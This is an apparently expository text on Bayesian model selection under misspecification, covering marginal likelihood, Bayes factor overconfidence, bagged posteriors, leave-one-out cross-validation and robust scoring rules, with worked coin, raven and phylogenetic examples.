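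Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the early forecasts from the sum. Their conditional marginal likelihood is

$$\sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},M),$$

which scores only the forecasts made after the model has learned from the first $m-1$ observations. In the example with waves, they trained on 85 points before scoring the rest, and averaged the result over 200 random orders. The larger model then won by 28.9 to 11.5. This is essentially Fong and Holmes's score with a preparatory phase, although Lotfi and colleagues arrived at it by a different argument.

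Lotfi and colleagues also gave the larger model a better prior, in which coefficients get smaller at higher frequencies, as they did in the curve that generated the data. With this prior, the larger model forecast well with both few points and many, and the marginal likelihood favored it. This gives some support to the "garbage in, garbage out" reply, but they could write down such a prior because they had generated the data themselves.

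They compared 25 neural-network image classifiers of different depths and widths on two standard sets of small photographs. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with higher marginal likelihoods tended to classify new images more accurately. As they widened the prior, this correlation became negative, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed. The conditional version correlated positively with accuracy under both narrow and wide priors.

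The approximation causes part of this failure. Nobody can compute the exact marginal likelihood of a large network, so Lotfi and colleagues used Laplace's method, which replaces the posterior with a single bell curve around one good setting of the weights. They note that it penalizes the number of parameters too heavily and misses other good settings. When they tuned the width of the prior to the training data, as the 2021 paper had done, the correlation across all 25 networks became positive again. For the purely convolutional networks, it remained negative unless they tuned a separate width for each layer.

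Tuning the prior in this way can undermine the forecasting interpretation, which assumes that the analyst fixed the prior before seeing the data. After our ten tosses, it is easy to write down a model that gives probability 1 to the exact sequence observed, and that model has a Bayes factor of 1,024 over the fair coin. Lotfi and colleagues produced a less obvious case by letting a small neural network set the prior mean of a regression and training it to maximize the marginal likelihood. The resulting model fitted the training points closely but made poor, overconfident predictions elsewhere. The conditional version has the same problem, since an analyst who tunes a model to it is still fitting the scored observations.

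Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that marginal likelihood still has successes in machine learning. It is the standard way to tune Gaussian processes, a flexible kind of regression for which it can be computed exactly, and it often works better there than cross-validation. Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022) used this exactness to get around the problem of approximation. In *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, they fitted Gaussian processes to the behaviour of untrained networks and found that the marginal likelihood of the training data under these surrogates could predict the networks' test error.

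*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) replies to Lotfi and colleagues with a theoretical argument. PAC-Bayes theorems put an upper bound on a model's error on new data, and the bound is tighter when the marginal likelihood is high. The primer calls the debate "far from concluded". Lotfi and colleagues accept this connection but deny that it justifies choosing models by marginal likelihood. Their position is stronger, because upper bounds on two models' errors do not show which error is smaller.

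The 2024 post *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"* challenges the assumptions of Lotfi and colleagues and questions how useful their conditional marginal likelihood is in deep learning. The score also requires a choice of $m$. A small $m$ brings back the early forecasts, while a large one leaves few observations to score. At $m=n$, the score is the log score of one held-out observation.

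## What posterior model probabilities do when every candidate is wrong

Unlike the log marginal likelihood, posterior model probabilities rest on the assumption that one of the candidates is true. If none is, every choice has the same zero-one loss of 1, so the argument for picking the most probable model no longer applies. Chib and Kuffner (2016) observe in *Bayes Factor Consistency* that no selection procedure can find the correct model if it is not among the candidates.

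One way to adapt zero-one loss is to assign a loss of 0 for choosing the candidate nearest the truth and 1 for choosing any other. Chib and Kuffner similarly redefine a consistent Bayes factor as one that, as the data grow, picks the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Bayes factors usually meet this standard, but a posterior probability of 99% does not mean that a model has a 99% chance of being the nearest.

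### Concentration on the nearest model

Suppose that independent observations come from a distribution $g$, and that models A and B are fully specified and both wrong. The log Bayes factor is the sum of $\log\,[p_A(y_i)/p_B(y_i)]$ over the observations. Each term has an average of $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_B)-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_A)$, so by the law of large numbers

$$\frac1n\log B_{AB}\;\to\;\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_B)-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_A).$$

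If A is nearer, the log Bayes factor in its favour grows in proportion to $n$, and the posterior probability of A tends to 1. For a fair coin, a model with a 42% chance of heads loses 0.0130 nats per toss and a model with a 60% chance loses 0.0204. The gap of 0.0074 adds up to about 7 nats over 1,000 tosses and 74 over 10,000. A gap of 74 nats gives odds of about $10^{32}$ to 1 for the 42% model.

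If the models have free parameters, each model's divergence is measured at its KL-closest parameter value. Any fixed gap between these divergences eventually outweighs the penalty for free parameters, which grows only with $\log n$. This literature builds on Berk (1966), *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, which showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior distribution of a parameter in a wrong model ends up confined to a fixed set of values, which may contain more than one. Chatterjee, Maitra and Bhattacharya (2017), in *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors*, proved the limit above for both independent observations and dependent data, such as time series. For choosing the variables in a regression, *Semi-parametric local variable selection under misspecification* (2024) proves that the probability of the best set tends to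 1 even though the model is wrong, and works out how fast.

In a large enough sample, the model with the highest posterior probability also has the best expected log score, at least among candidates whose parameters the data determine precisely. This weakens the objection that Bayes factors ignore distance from the truth.

The result holds only under several conditions. One candidate must be strictly closer to the true distribution than the rest, and the prior must give some probability to parameter values near that candidate's KL-closest one. The average log score per observation must converge, which excludes data from a process whose behavior keeps changing. Very flexible models also need a restriction on their size, such as the one in Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006). *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear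 Models* (2014) reports that these conditions can fail in a problem as ordinary as linear regression.

"Nearest" also means nearest in KL divergence, which may not be the distance an analyst cares about. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that the log score falls without limit as the probability a model gives an outcome approaches zero, so a few outliers can determine which parameter value is nearest. Suppose 99% of observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 1% come from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The KL-closest normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1.41, much too wide for 99% of the data.

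### Nearer is not the same as near

Suppose we toss a fair coin 1,000 times, get 500 heads, and compare a model with a 10% chance of heads to one with an 11% chance. The Bayes factor for the 11% model is about $2\times10^{18}$. Its posterior probability is 100% to many decimal places, yet it predicts badly, with an expected log loss 0.47 nats per toss higher than that of the true 50% model.

Models with a 51% and a 52% chance of heads lose only 0.0002 and 0.0008 nats per toss. After 100,000 tosses, the expected log Bayes factor is 60 nats in favour of the 51% model, and its posterior probability is again practically 100%. The posterior probabilities are the same for two very bad models as for two very good ones. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (Choi, Spencer and Miller, 2026) criticises posterior probabilities on these grounds, since a model may have a high probability simply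 because the alternatives are worse. The paper therefore estimates the differences in KL divergence directly.

### Two coins that are equally wrong

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show that when two wrong models are equally far from the truth, the posterior probability of each tends to be near 0 or 1 in large samples instead of settling at one half. Their simplest example is a fair coin and two candidate models, one with a 40% chance of heads and the other with a 60% chance. Each has a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth of 0.0204 nats per toss.

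Suppose we toss a fair coin and compare two wrong models, one giving heads a probability of 60% and the other 40%, starting from even odds. Each head multiplies the odds for the 60% model by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The log Bayes factor therefore moves up or down by 0.405 with equal probability on each toss. It follows a random walk, whose typical distance from zero after $n$ tosses grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. The odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there have been. After 1,000 tosses, an excess of 32 heads is quite ordinary, but it gives odds of 431,000 to 1 for the 60% model.

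| Tosses | Chance that the posterior probability is between 1% and 99% | Odds if the excess of heads or tails is one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% | 370,000 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 8.8% | $4\times10^{17}$ to 1 |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | $5\times10^{55}$ to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | $10^{176}$ to 1 |

With a million tosses, then, the analyst will almost surely reject one of the two models with near certainty, and chance determines which. Chatterjee and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it concerns the log Bayes factor divided by $n$. An excess of 1,000 heads in a million tosses gives a log Bayes factor of 405, or only 0.0004 per toss.

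The swing does no harm if you must forecast with one of the two models, since both forecast equally badly, but it does if you average them. An even mixture of the two forecasts is 50% heads, which is exactly right. Stacking would keep both models, but Bayesian model averaging soon puts nearly all its weight on one and loses 0.02 nats per toss.

Yang and Zhu find that the swing does not happen when two wrong models become the same distribution at their KL-closest parameter values. The posterior probability still varies from one data set to the next, but it does not go to the extremes. Suppose that a balance has no bias, and that one model gives it an unknown positive bias and the other an unknown negative one. If both models have the right measurement error, the posterior probability of each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the sample. This need not mislead a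 careful analyst, because the estimated bias will be close to zero under both models.

### Confident before it is reliable

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties behave much like them until the sample is large. Let $\delta$ be the gap in KL divergence between two models and $s$ the standard deviation of the change in the log Bayes factor from one observation. After $n$ observations, the log Bayes factor has mean $n\delta$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt n$. Posterior probabilities become extreme once $s\sqrt n$ reaches a few nats, but they reliably favour the nearer model only when $n$ is well above $(s/\delta)^2$.

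For the fair coin, the 42% model is nearer the truth than the 60% model, with $\delta=0.0074$ and $s=0.364$. The mean log Bayes factor therefore does not equal its standard deviation until about 2,400 tosses, when both are about 18 nats. Yang and Zhu calculate that after 1,000 tosses, the 60% model has a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets. The chance of this is above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

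Replacing the 60% model with one that has a 40% chance of heads leaves the gap unchanged, because both are equally far from 50%, but Yang and Zhu report that strong support for the worse model no longer occurs. The 40% and 42% models make similar forecasts, so $s$ is only 0.041, and the mean exceeds the standard deviation after about 31 tosses, long before the Bayes factor can become large. The risk of strong support for the worse model is therefore greatest when the candidates are wrong in opposite directions.

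This also shows why a model's posterior probability is not the probability that it is the nearest one. Suppose that 517 of 1,000 tosses are heads. The Bayes factor for the 60% model over the 42% model is 139, so at even prior odds the 60% model has a posterior probability of 99.3%. The 60% model is the nearer one if the coin's true chance of heads is above 51.0%. With a uniform prior on the true chance, the posterior probability of that is 67%. The two figures differ because the 99.3% is calculated as if the chance of heads were exactly 42% or exactly 60%.

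### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian model selection can strongly support conflicting family trees for the same species. Biologists use the method to work out these trees from DNA, treating each possible tree as a model. The first such analysis, of five species of great apes, used only 739 positions in the genome and gave its preferred tree a probability of 0.9999. Probabilities of 100% later became so common that many authors report only the lower ones. But studies of the same species have found such support for different trees, depending on which species they included or whether they analysed DNA or proteins.

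Estimating a tree from DNA requires a model of how DNA changes over time, and that model is certainly a simplification. To study the effect of this, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species on a known tree with a very short internal branch. They made some positions change faster than others, but their analysis assumed that all changed at the same rate. All three possible trees therefore gave wrong models, and the true tree gave the least wrong one. Yang and Zhu ran 1,000 simulations at each sequence length.

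| Length of the DNA sequence | True tree has a probability below 1% | A wrong tree has a probability above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

With enough data, the true tree gets the highest posterior probability, as it must in theory. But a biologist with 10,000 positions would have been more likely to report a wrong tree with near certainty than one with 1,000. The simulation used one tree, chosen to be hard, with one kind of misspecification, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often published trees are wrong.

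Yang and Zhu consider the reply that the fault lies not in Bayes's theorem but in "user error", since the analyst left the true model off the list. This is a good reply for the coin. If we add a fair coin to the 40% and 60% models, 516 heads in 1,000 tosses favour it over the 60% model by about a million to one. Even without the fair-coin model, a check of fit would reveal the problem, because 516 is more than five standard deviations below the 600 heads expected under the 60% model.

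It is less helpful for trees, because three decades of research have produced elaborate models of DNA change and none is exactly right. Some biologists have proposed adding a star-shaped tree, in which all the species split at once, to the list. Yang and Zhu answer that such a tree may be biologically implausible and that the results then depend heavily on its prior probability. They also consider extreme sensitivity to the assumed model a defect in any inference method.

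### An economic model and a brain scan

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the same problem in published research. Their first case is a model of the economy by Smets and Wouters, the starting point for many central bank models. Smets and Wouters compared their base model with eight variants that each fixed certain parameters. One variant had a posterior probability of 0.99.

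Oelrich and colleagues built 1,000 alternative data sets by resampling blocks of the original time series (the bootstrap) and recalculated the model probabilities for each. In 35% of the data sets one model had a probability above 0.99, but five different models did so across those data sets. Smets and Wouters apparently did not put much weight on the 0.99 either, since they kept using their base model.

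The second case is a brain-imaging study of 25 people listening to speech, designed to find which of three regions receives the sound. The posterior probability for one region was 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the participants, a noticeable share of the data sets gave conclusive evidence for a different region, and few gave weak evidence either way. Resampling 25 people is only a rough guide to what a new study would find, but it is enough to cast doubt on a probability of 1.00.

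They then derived the variance of the log Bayes factor for two linear regressions with the same known error variance. Let $K$ be the KL divergence between the two models' best approximations to the truth, added up over all observations. Let $D$ be the number of degrees of freedom that the two models do not share, slightly reduced by the prior, and let $r$ be the true error variance divided by the assumed one. Their formula then becomes

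$$\mathrm{Var}(\log B)=2rK+\tfrac12 r^2D .$$

If the two best approximations differ by 0.05 nats per observation, $K$ is 50 after 1,000 observations. With $r=1$, the log Bayes factor then has a standard deviation of at least 10, while a value of 4.6 is enough for a posterior probability of 99%. For the two coins, the first term nearly matches the variance of the random walk. The KL divergence between the 40% and 60% models is 0.081 nats per toss, so $2K$ is 0.162 per toss, and the exact variance is 0.164.

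The distance between either model and the truth does not appear in the formula, although models that are far from the truth can differ more from each other. Variable selection is less prone to overconfidence, since the candidate regressions usually share most of their variables. Comparisons among a few very different theories are more prone to it, and these are the comparisons for which scientists most want a Bayes factor. Overconfidence is worse when the models assume too little noise, since $r$ is then above 1.

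A general remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less. Jewson reviews several ways to choose the power, mostly for estimating parameters. For our two equally wrong coins, a fixed power only delays the problem. A power of 0.1 makes each step of the random walk a tenth as long, so the posterior probability takes 100 times as many tosses to become as extreme.

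### Bagged posteriors

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, use resampling both to test posterior model probabilities and to correct them. They draw $M$ observations at random with replacement from the original $N$, calculate the posterior model probabilities and repeat, typically 100 times. A model's bagged posterior probability is the average of its posterior probabilities over these data sets.

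For the 40% and 60% coins after 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior probability of the 60% model is 99.9998%. With $M=N$, the bagged probability is about 84%, because about 84% of the resampled data sets have more heads than tails. A uniform prior on the coin's true chance of heads also gives a probability of about 84% that this chance is nearer 60% than 40%. In this example, the bagged probability is therefore close to the one we wanted, the probability that a model is the nearest of the candidates to the truth.

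Huggins and Miller prove that when two models are equally wrong and make different forecasts, the ordinary posterior probability of each tends to 0 or 1 with equal chance. The bagged probability with $M=N$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so one of the models still gets more than 95% in a tenth of data sets. The bagged probability tends to one half if $M$ grows more slowly than $N$ but faster than $\sqrt N$. They suggest $M=N^{0.95}$ by default and $M=N^{0.75}$ when the models are probably quite wrong and data are plentiful. For the 516 heads, these choices give bagged probabilities of about 80% and 66%.

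Bagging also helps when one model is better. Suppose that the expected log Bayes factor is two standard deviations in favour of the better model. In a large sample, the ordinary posterior all but rules out that model in about 1 data set in 44. The bagged posterior gives the worse model more than 90% in about 1 in 2,000. (Huggins and Miller give 7 in 100,000 for this, but their theorem implies about 52.)

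They tested the method on the DNA of 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using several models of how the sequences change. For each model, they split the data in half and, from each half, found the set of trees that held 99% of the posterior probability. The table shows how much probability the two sets had in common. The ranges for the bagged posteriors, with $M=N$, allow for the randomness of resampling.

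| Model of sequence change | Ordinary posterior | Bagged posterior |
|---|---|---|
| JC, the simplest DNA model | 0% | 21–32% |
| HKY | 9% | 26–35% |
| GTR | 38% | 36–44% |
| mtmam, for amino acids | 0% | 0.3–1.5% |

Under the simplest model, the ordinary posteriors from two halves of the same data set ruled out each other's trees. Bagging removed that contradiction but made little difference for GTR, where the ordinary posteriors already agreed fairly well, or for mtmam, where neither method produced much agreement. Some of the improvement is automatic, because bagging spreads probability over more trees, which makes any two sets of trees more likely to overlap. To check for this, Huggins and Miller used the most complex DNA model as a benchmark. Its ordinary posterior put 99% of the probability on two trees. The bagged posteriors of the other DNA models gave those two trees between 21%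 and 74%, whereas the ordinary posterior of the simplest model gave them none.

Bagging takes about 100 times as much computing, though the calculations can run in parallel, and the theory covers only independent observations. When one of the candidates is true, bagging is a little too cautious. It also does not measure how close the best candidate is to the truth. If a coin is fair and the candidates put the chance of heads at 10% and 11%, practically every resampled data set favours 11%, so the bagged probability of that model is also close to 100%, even though it is far from the truth.

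## Estimating forecasting accuracy from held-out data

An analyst choosing among wrong models wants the one whose forecasts are closest to the true distribution, but cannot measure that distance directly because the true distribution is unknown. The KL divergence from the true distribution to a model is the true distribution's expected log score minus the model's. Since the true distribution's score is the same for every model, the model with the highest expected log score is the closest in KL divergence. The analyst can estimate each model's expected log score by averaging its log score over observations not used to fit it.

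### Leave-one-out cross-validation

In leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO), the analyst removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, takes the log score of its forecast for the missing observation, and puts the observation back. After repeating this for every observation, the analyst adds up the scores:

$$\mathrm{elpd}_{\mathrm{loo}}(M)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M),$$

where $y_{-i}$ stands for all the data except $y_i$. The sum estimates the model's total log score on $n$ new observations.

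Our coin landed heads 7 times in 10. If we hold out one of the heads, the other 9 tosses include 6 heads, and model U's probability of heads is 7/11. If we hold out a tail, the other 9 include 7 heads, and its probability of tails is 3/11. Model U's total log score over the 10 held-out tosses is 7 log(7/11) + 3 log(3/11), or −7.06. The fair coin's is −6.93, which is 0.13 nats higher.

This score is $n$ times the leave-one-out term in the sum that Fong and Holmes showed equals the log marginal likelihood. Of the terms in that sum, the leave-one-out term uses the most training data, so the prior usually has little effect on it. In the earlier example of 100 observations with an average of 0.3, widening the prior reversed which model the Bayes factor favored. If the observations have a standard deviation of 1, the same change moves the nonzero-mean model's LOO lead only from 3.51 to 3.50.

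### Avoiding the refits

Refitting a model once for every observation can take a long time. Software usually represents a posterior distribution by several thousand random draws of the parameters, and importance sampling avoids refitting by reusing the draws from the full data. Vehtari and Bockting (2026) explain in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* that the full posterior is proportional to the posterior without $y_i$ times the likelihood of $y_i$. Giving each draw $\theta_s$ a weight of $1/p(y_i\mid\theta_s)$ therefore cancels the effect of $y_i$. The estimated forecast probability of $y_i$ then simplifies to one divided by the average weight. For a head in our data, the weight is $1/\theta$, which averages 11/7 over the full posterior, so the forecast is 7/11, the same as from refitting.

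However, a few draws under which $y_i$ is very improbable can receive enormous weights. Pareto smoothing fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights (about 190 of 4,000 draws) and replaces them with smoothed values. The distribution's estimated shape, $\hat k$, measures how heavy the tail is. With more than about 2,000 draws, the estimate for an observation is reliable if $\hat k$ is at most 0.7. The usual advice is to refit the model once for each observation with a higher $\hat k$, leaving that observation out. A high value is also a sign that the observation has a large influence on the model.

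Vehtari and Bockting ran these methods 100 times on each of 37 combinations of models and data sets. They found that the smoothed estimate is trustworthy only when every $\hat k$ is below 0.7. Even refitting can fail, for instance when the held-out observation is an outlier, because only rare draws give it much probability and a finite sample may miss them. They also point out that importance sampling uses the same draws for every observation, so the errors tend to go in the same direction. Software that treats these errors as independent underestimates the error in the total.

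### The standard error of a difference

Even a perfectly computed LOO score is only an estimate, because another data set would have given a different one. To compare models A and B, the analyst takes the difference $d_i$ between their scores on each observation and adds up the differences. The usual standard error of the sum is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference. For our coin, U scores 0.24 better than F on each head and 0.61 worse on each tail. The standard error is 1.29, ten times the fair coin's lead of 0.13, so ten tosses cannot tell us which model forecasts better.

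Some observations are hard for every model to forecast. Taking the difference between two models' scores on each observation cancels this shared difficulty. An analyst can also plot these differences to see which observations account for the result.

### Time series

Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) is a poor test of a model that has to forecast. Removing Wednesday from a series of daily prices leaves the model with both Tuesday and Thursday, which makes Wednesday much easier to predict. Suppose that a price follows a random walk whose daily steps have variance 1. A forecast from the day before has an error variance of 1, but a prediction from the days on either side has an error variance of ½. LOO would therefore overstate the expected log score by 0.35 nats a day. It can also rank models wrongly, since a model that fills gaps well may forecast badly.

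The remedy for time series is leave-future-out cross-validation. The analyst fits the model to an initial stretch of the series, scores its forecast of the next observation, adds that observation to the training data and repeats. The log scores of these one-step forecasts sum to the log marginal likelihood without its early terms, which Lotfi and colleagues proposed as a score for neural networks. If the model will be used to forecast a month ahead, the analyst should score its month-ahead forecasts instead.

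If a study has many measurements from each patient and the aim is to predict measurements for new patients, the analyst should hold out all of one patient's measurements at a time. Importance sampling often fails here, because removing so many observations can change the posterior greatly.

### A dispute about ravens and coins

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, objected that LOO never gives conclusive support to a simple law, however much data is consistent with it. In their first example, every raven observed is black. Under one model, all ravens are black. Under the other, each raven is black with unknown probability $\theta$, which has a uniform prior.

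After $n-1$ black ravens, the second model gives the next one a probability of $n/(n+1)$ of being black. The general law gives it a probability of 1, so its log score is a perfect 0. The law's total lead under LOO is $n\log\frac{n+1}{n}$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows because the second model loses about $1/n$ on each of the $n$ ravens.

Gronau and Wagenmakers turn LOO scores into weights by treating them as log marginal likelihoods. The table compares the law's weight with its posterior probability at even prior odds.

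| Black ravens | Lead of the law under LOO | LOO weight of the law | Posterior probability of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 72.2% | 91.7% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 73.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 73.1% | 99.9% |

The weight cannot exceed 73.1%. A lead of 1 nat corresponds to a Bayes factor of 2.7, in the lowest category on Kass and Raftery's scale.

In this example the limit depends on the prior. For a beta prior with parameters $a$ and $b$, the lead approaches $b$. With $a=b=0.5$, a common default, the law's weight is 67% after one black raven and falls towards 62% as more black ravens appear.

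In one of the other two examples, a coin lands heads exactly half the time and the simple model is a fair coin. In the other, normal data average exactly zero and the simple model has a mean of zero. In both, the simple model's lead approaches 1 for every prior Gronau and Wagenmakers considered. They attribute this to the training data. The simple model has no parameter to fit, whereas the complex model's parameter is fitted to all but one of the observations before the prediction is tested. They suggest either penalizing complex models for having already seen these data or training on a smaller share of the data as the sample grows. Jun Shao proved in 1993 that reducing the training share can make cross-validation settle on the true model.

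Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of “Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection”*, answered that this was neither new nor important. The complex model contains the simple one, and their forecasts converge as data accumulate. Vehtari and colleagues see little difference between reporting that a fair coin is the best model and reporting that the best model has an unknown $\theta$ that turns out to be about ½. In his blog post, Vehtari said he was surprised that the weights were so far above ½, since two models that forecast equally well should get equal weight.

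They also objected that the weights ignore the uncertainty in the LOO scores, and recommended stacking weights instead. They conceded that accounting for it would make no difference in these three examples, because the artificial data are so regular that the estimated uncertainty is zero. They regarded this as a warning about LOO, which assumes that future data will resemble the sample. If one raven in 10,000 were white, a sample of 1,000 would still be entirely black 90% of the time, and LOO would then favor the false law that all ravens are black. Cross-validation also needs far more data than the posterior distribution of the parameter to detect a small departure from a law, and they called this "the price we pay for not trusting any model".

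In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) said that psychologists build models to explain behaviour and that prediction is mostly a means to that end. A researcher who asks whether a general law holds wants to know how strongly the data support it, which LOO does not measure. They also criticized stacking, giving an example in which it assigns no weight to the best of three models.

They disputed the claim that Bayes factors require a true model on the list. In their view, prior probabilities express only how plausible the candidates are relative to one another. Anyone who rejects such probabilities for models should also reject them for parameters, since the line between the two is arbitrary. For example, suppose a transplanted tumour takes hold with probability $(1/2)^k$, where $k$ is the number of genes involved, from 1 to 10. We can describe this as one model with an unknown $k$ or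 as ten models. Bayes's theorem gives the same answer either way, but the result of a LOO analysis can depend on the description.

Finally, they argued that all data form a time series, because participants in an experiment arrive one after another, so LOO always uses the future to predict the past. This argument is weaker, because if the order of the participants carries no information, data from later participants are no more useful for predicting earlier ones than the reverse.

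Vehtari and colleagues ask which model will forecast the next observation better, while Gronau and Wagenmakers ask how much the data should raise our confidence in a law. Both have a good answer to their own question. After 1,000 black ravens, the law that all ravens are black gives the next raven a 100% chance of being black and the other model gives it 99.9%, a difference that would matter to hardly anyone. But the law gives a 100% chance that the next million ravens will all be black, while the other model gives 0.1%. So even a forecaster may need to distinguish the models if a single exception in a long series would have serious consequences.

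The limit on LOO's support also depends on whether the models overlap. In another commentary, Richard Shiffrin and Suyog Chandramouli showed that the limit disappears if the hypotheses share no parameter values and the simple one covers an interval. For example, if a coin is nearly fair and the competing model assumes a probability of heads of at least 55%, that model's forecasts never converge to the true probability. If the coin is exactly fair, they score worse than the true probability by at least 0.005 nats per toss on average, or 50 nats over 10,000 tosses.

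### Noisy differences

The standard error of the LOO difference is least reliable when two models make similar forecasts. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) compared a regression with one that had an extra variable, simulating 2,000 data sets of 16 to 1,024 observations for each of several settings. The standard error was usually too small when the extra variable had little or no effect, or when the sample was small. When the variable had no effect, the LOO difference and the true difference in forecasting accuracy were negatively correlated.

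Suppose we compare a model that fixes a normal mean at zero with a larger model that estimates it under a wide prior. The true mean is zero, but by chance the sample average is two standard errors away. Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) then gives the larger model a lead of about 1 nat, although that model would do about 2 nats worse on the same number of new observations. The further the sample average falls from zero, the more useful the extra parameter looks and the more estimating it harms prediction. In this example, LOO picks the larger model about 16% of the time, and more data do not reduce that figure.

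Sivula and colleagues add that when the forecasts are so similar, choosing either model loses little accuracy, and the posterior distribution of the extra parameter may be more informative. Outliers are a more serious problem because a single observation 20 standard deviations from its expected value could bias the estimated difference in either direction, so Sivula and colleagues advise checking the models for misfit before comparing them.

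McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, advise extra care when the difference is smaller than about 4. This has become a rule of thumb in applied work. For example, *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for experimental psychology* treats one model as substantially better only if the difference is above 4 and more than twice its standard error.

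The rule helps show whether a difference is real, but not whether it matters, because the LOO total grows with the sample just as the log Bayes factor does. In Gelman and Rubin's example, the model that estimates the mean leads by 4.0 with a standard error of 3.2 at 100,000 observations, and by 49 with a standard error of 10 at a million. The second lead is decisive, but dividing it by $n$ gives an average gain of only about 0.00005 per forecast.

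### Choosing the best of many models

The model with the highest LOO score is likely to be one whose score happened to come out too high. McLatchie and Vehtari call this selection-induced bias. If $K$ models all forecast equally well and their estimated scores vary independently around a baseline with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of them will appear to beat the baseline by about

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{K-\tfrac12}{K}\right),$$

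where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The table gives the apparent lead for $\sigma=2$ nats.

| Equally good models | Apparent lead in standard deviations | Apparent lead in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.58 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.29 | 6.6 |

A difference of 4 is therefore not enough to rule out chance when someone has tried 100 models. McLatchie and Vehtari estimate $\sigma$ from the better half of the observed scores and treat the models as practically equivalent if the best one's lead is smaller than the value the formula gives.

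In a simulation with 100 observations, each candidate regression used one variable, and at most one of the variables had any effect. With 100 candidates, the selected model's score was clearly too optimistic until the real effect reached about 0.3, on a scale where the outcome had a standard deviation of 1. However, the selected model forecast almost as well as the best available model. A score can therefore be inflated even when the choice of model is good, and the inflation does less harm if nobody relies on the score itself.

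The bias can build up when an analyst makes many successive choices. Forward search, for example, starts with no variables and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the LOO score most. Once the useful variables are in, the score may keep rising while accuracy on new data levels off or falls. One sign of this is that a small model appears to outperform the full one. The safest check is to repeat the entire search with part of the data held out, but this can be very slow. The correction by formula takes seconds or minutes and includes a test, based on $\hat k$, for cases where its assumptions fail.

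### The score decides what counts as wrong

The log score can mislead if one model forecasts probabilities and another forecasts densities. In *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Yao (2020) imagine a radiation test kit that reads 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The true model has an expected log score of −0.33. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 is plainly wrong, but it scores −0.27. It scores higher because its density at zero is 1.33, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1.

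The normal model's score also depends on the unit of measurement. Changing from milliroentgens to roentgens makes each density 1,000 times as high and adds 6.9 nats per reading, while the true model's score stays the same. (Gelman and Yao give the increase as the log of a million, but the units differ by a factor of 1,000.) If we assume that the kit rounds to the nearest whole number and score the probability that the normal model gives to each reading, its score falls to −0.39, below the true model's. But Gelman and Yao point out that we may not be able to tell from a few readings of 0 and 1 whether the quantity is discrete or the kit has rounded it. A Bayes factor that mixed probabilities with densities would also depend on the unit.

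Even when all the forecasts are densities, the log score penalizes surprises without limit. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, replace it with a family of proper scores:

$$S_\beta(p,y)=\frac{p(y)^{\beta-1}}{\beta-1}-\frac1\beta\int p(t)^\beta\,dt .$$

As $\beta$ approaches 1, this becomes the log score apart from a constant. When $\beta$ is above 1, the score limits how much any single observation can lower it. Under a normal forecast, the log score of an observation 10 standard deviations from the centre is 50 nats lower than that of one at the centre, and at 20 standard deviations it is 200 nats lower. With $\beta=1.1$, the gaps are 9.06 and 9.12. Choi and colleagues use the same score in place of the likelihood when they update each model's parameters, then estimate its expected value by LOO. In large samples, under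 certain conditions, this method selects the model closest to the truth by the distance that the score implies.

They began with simulated data in which 80% of the observations came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and 20% from one with standard deviation 10, both centred on zero. One candidate was a normal model with standard deviation 1, which could fit the centre but not the outliers. The other had heavy tails, but its centre was wrongly fixed at 3. As the sample grew, the log score increasingly selected the heavy-tailed model, whereas $\beta=1.1$ increasingly selected the normal one.

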